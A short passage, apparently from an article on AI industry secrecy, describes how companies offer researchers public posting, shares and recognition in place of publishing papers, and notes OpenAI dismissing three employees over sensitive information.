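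Companies also gave researchers substitutes for papers. According to Curi, they let staff boast about successes, criticise rivals and argue about AI on X (formerly Twitter). These posts bring public recognition without revealing any method, which might satisfy the scientists Sauermann and Roach described as publishing mainly for recognition. Shares are another form of compensation, and they give researchers a personal stake in secrecy because the shares can lose value if a technique leaks to a competitor.

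This freedom to speak has limits. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" it relied on to keep its systems safe.
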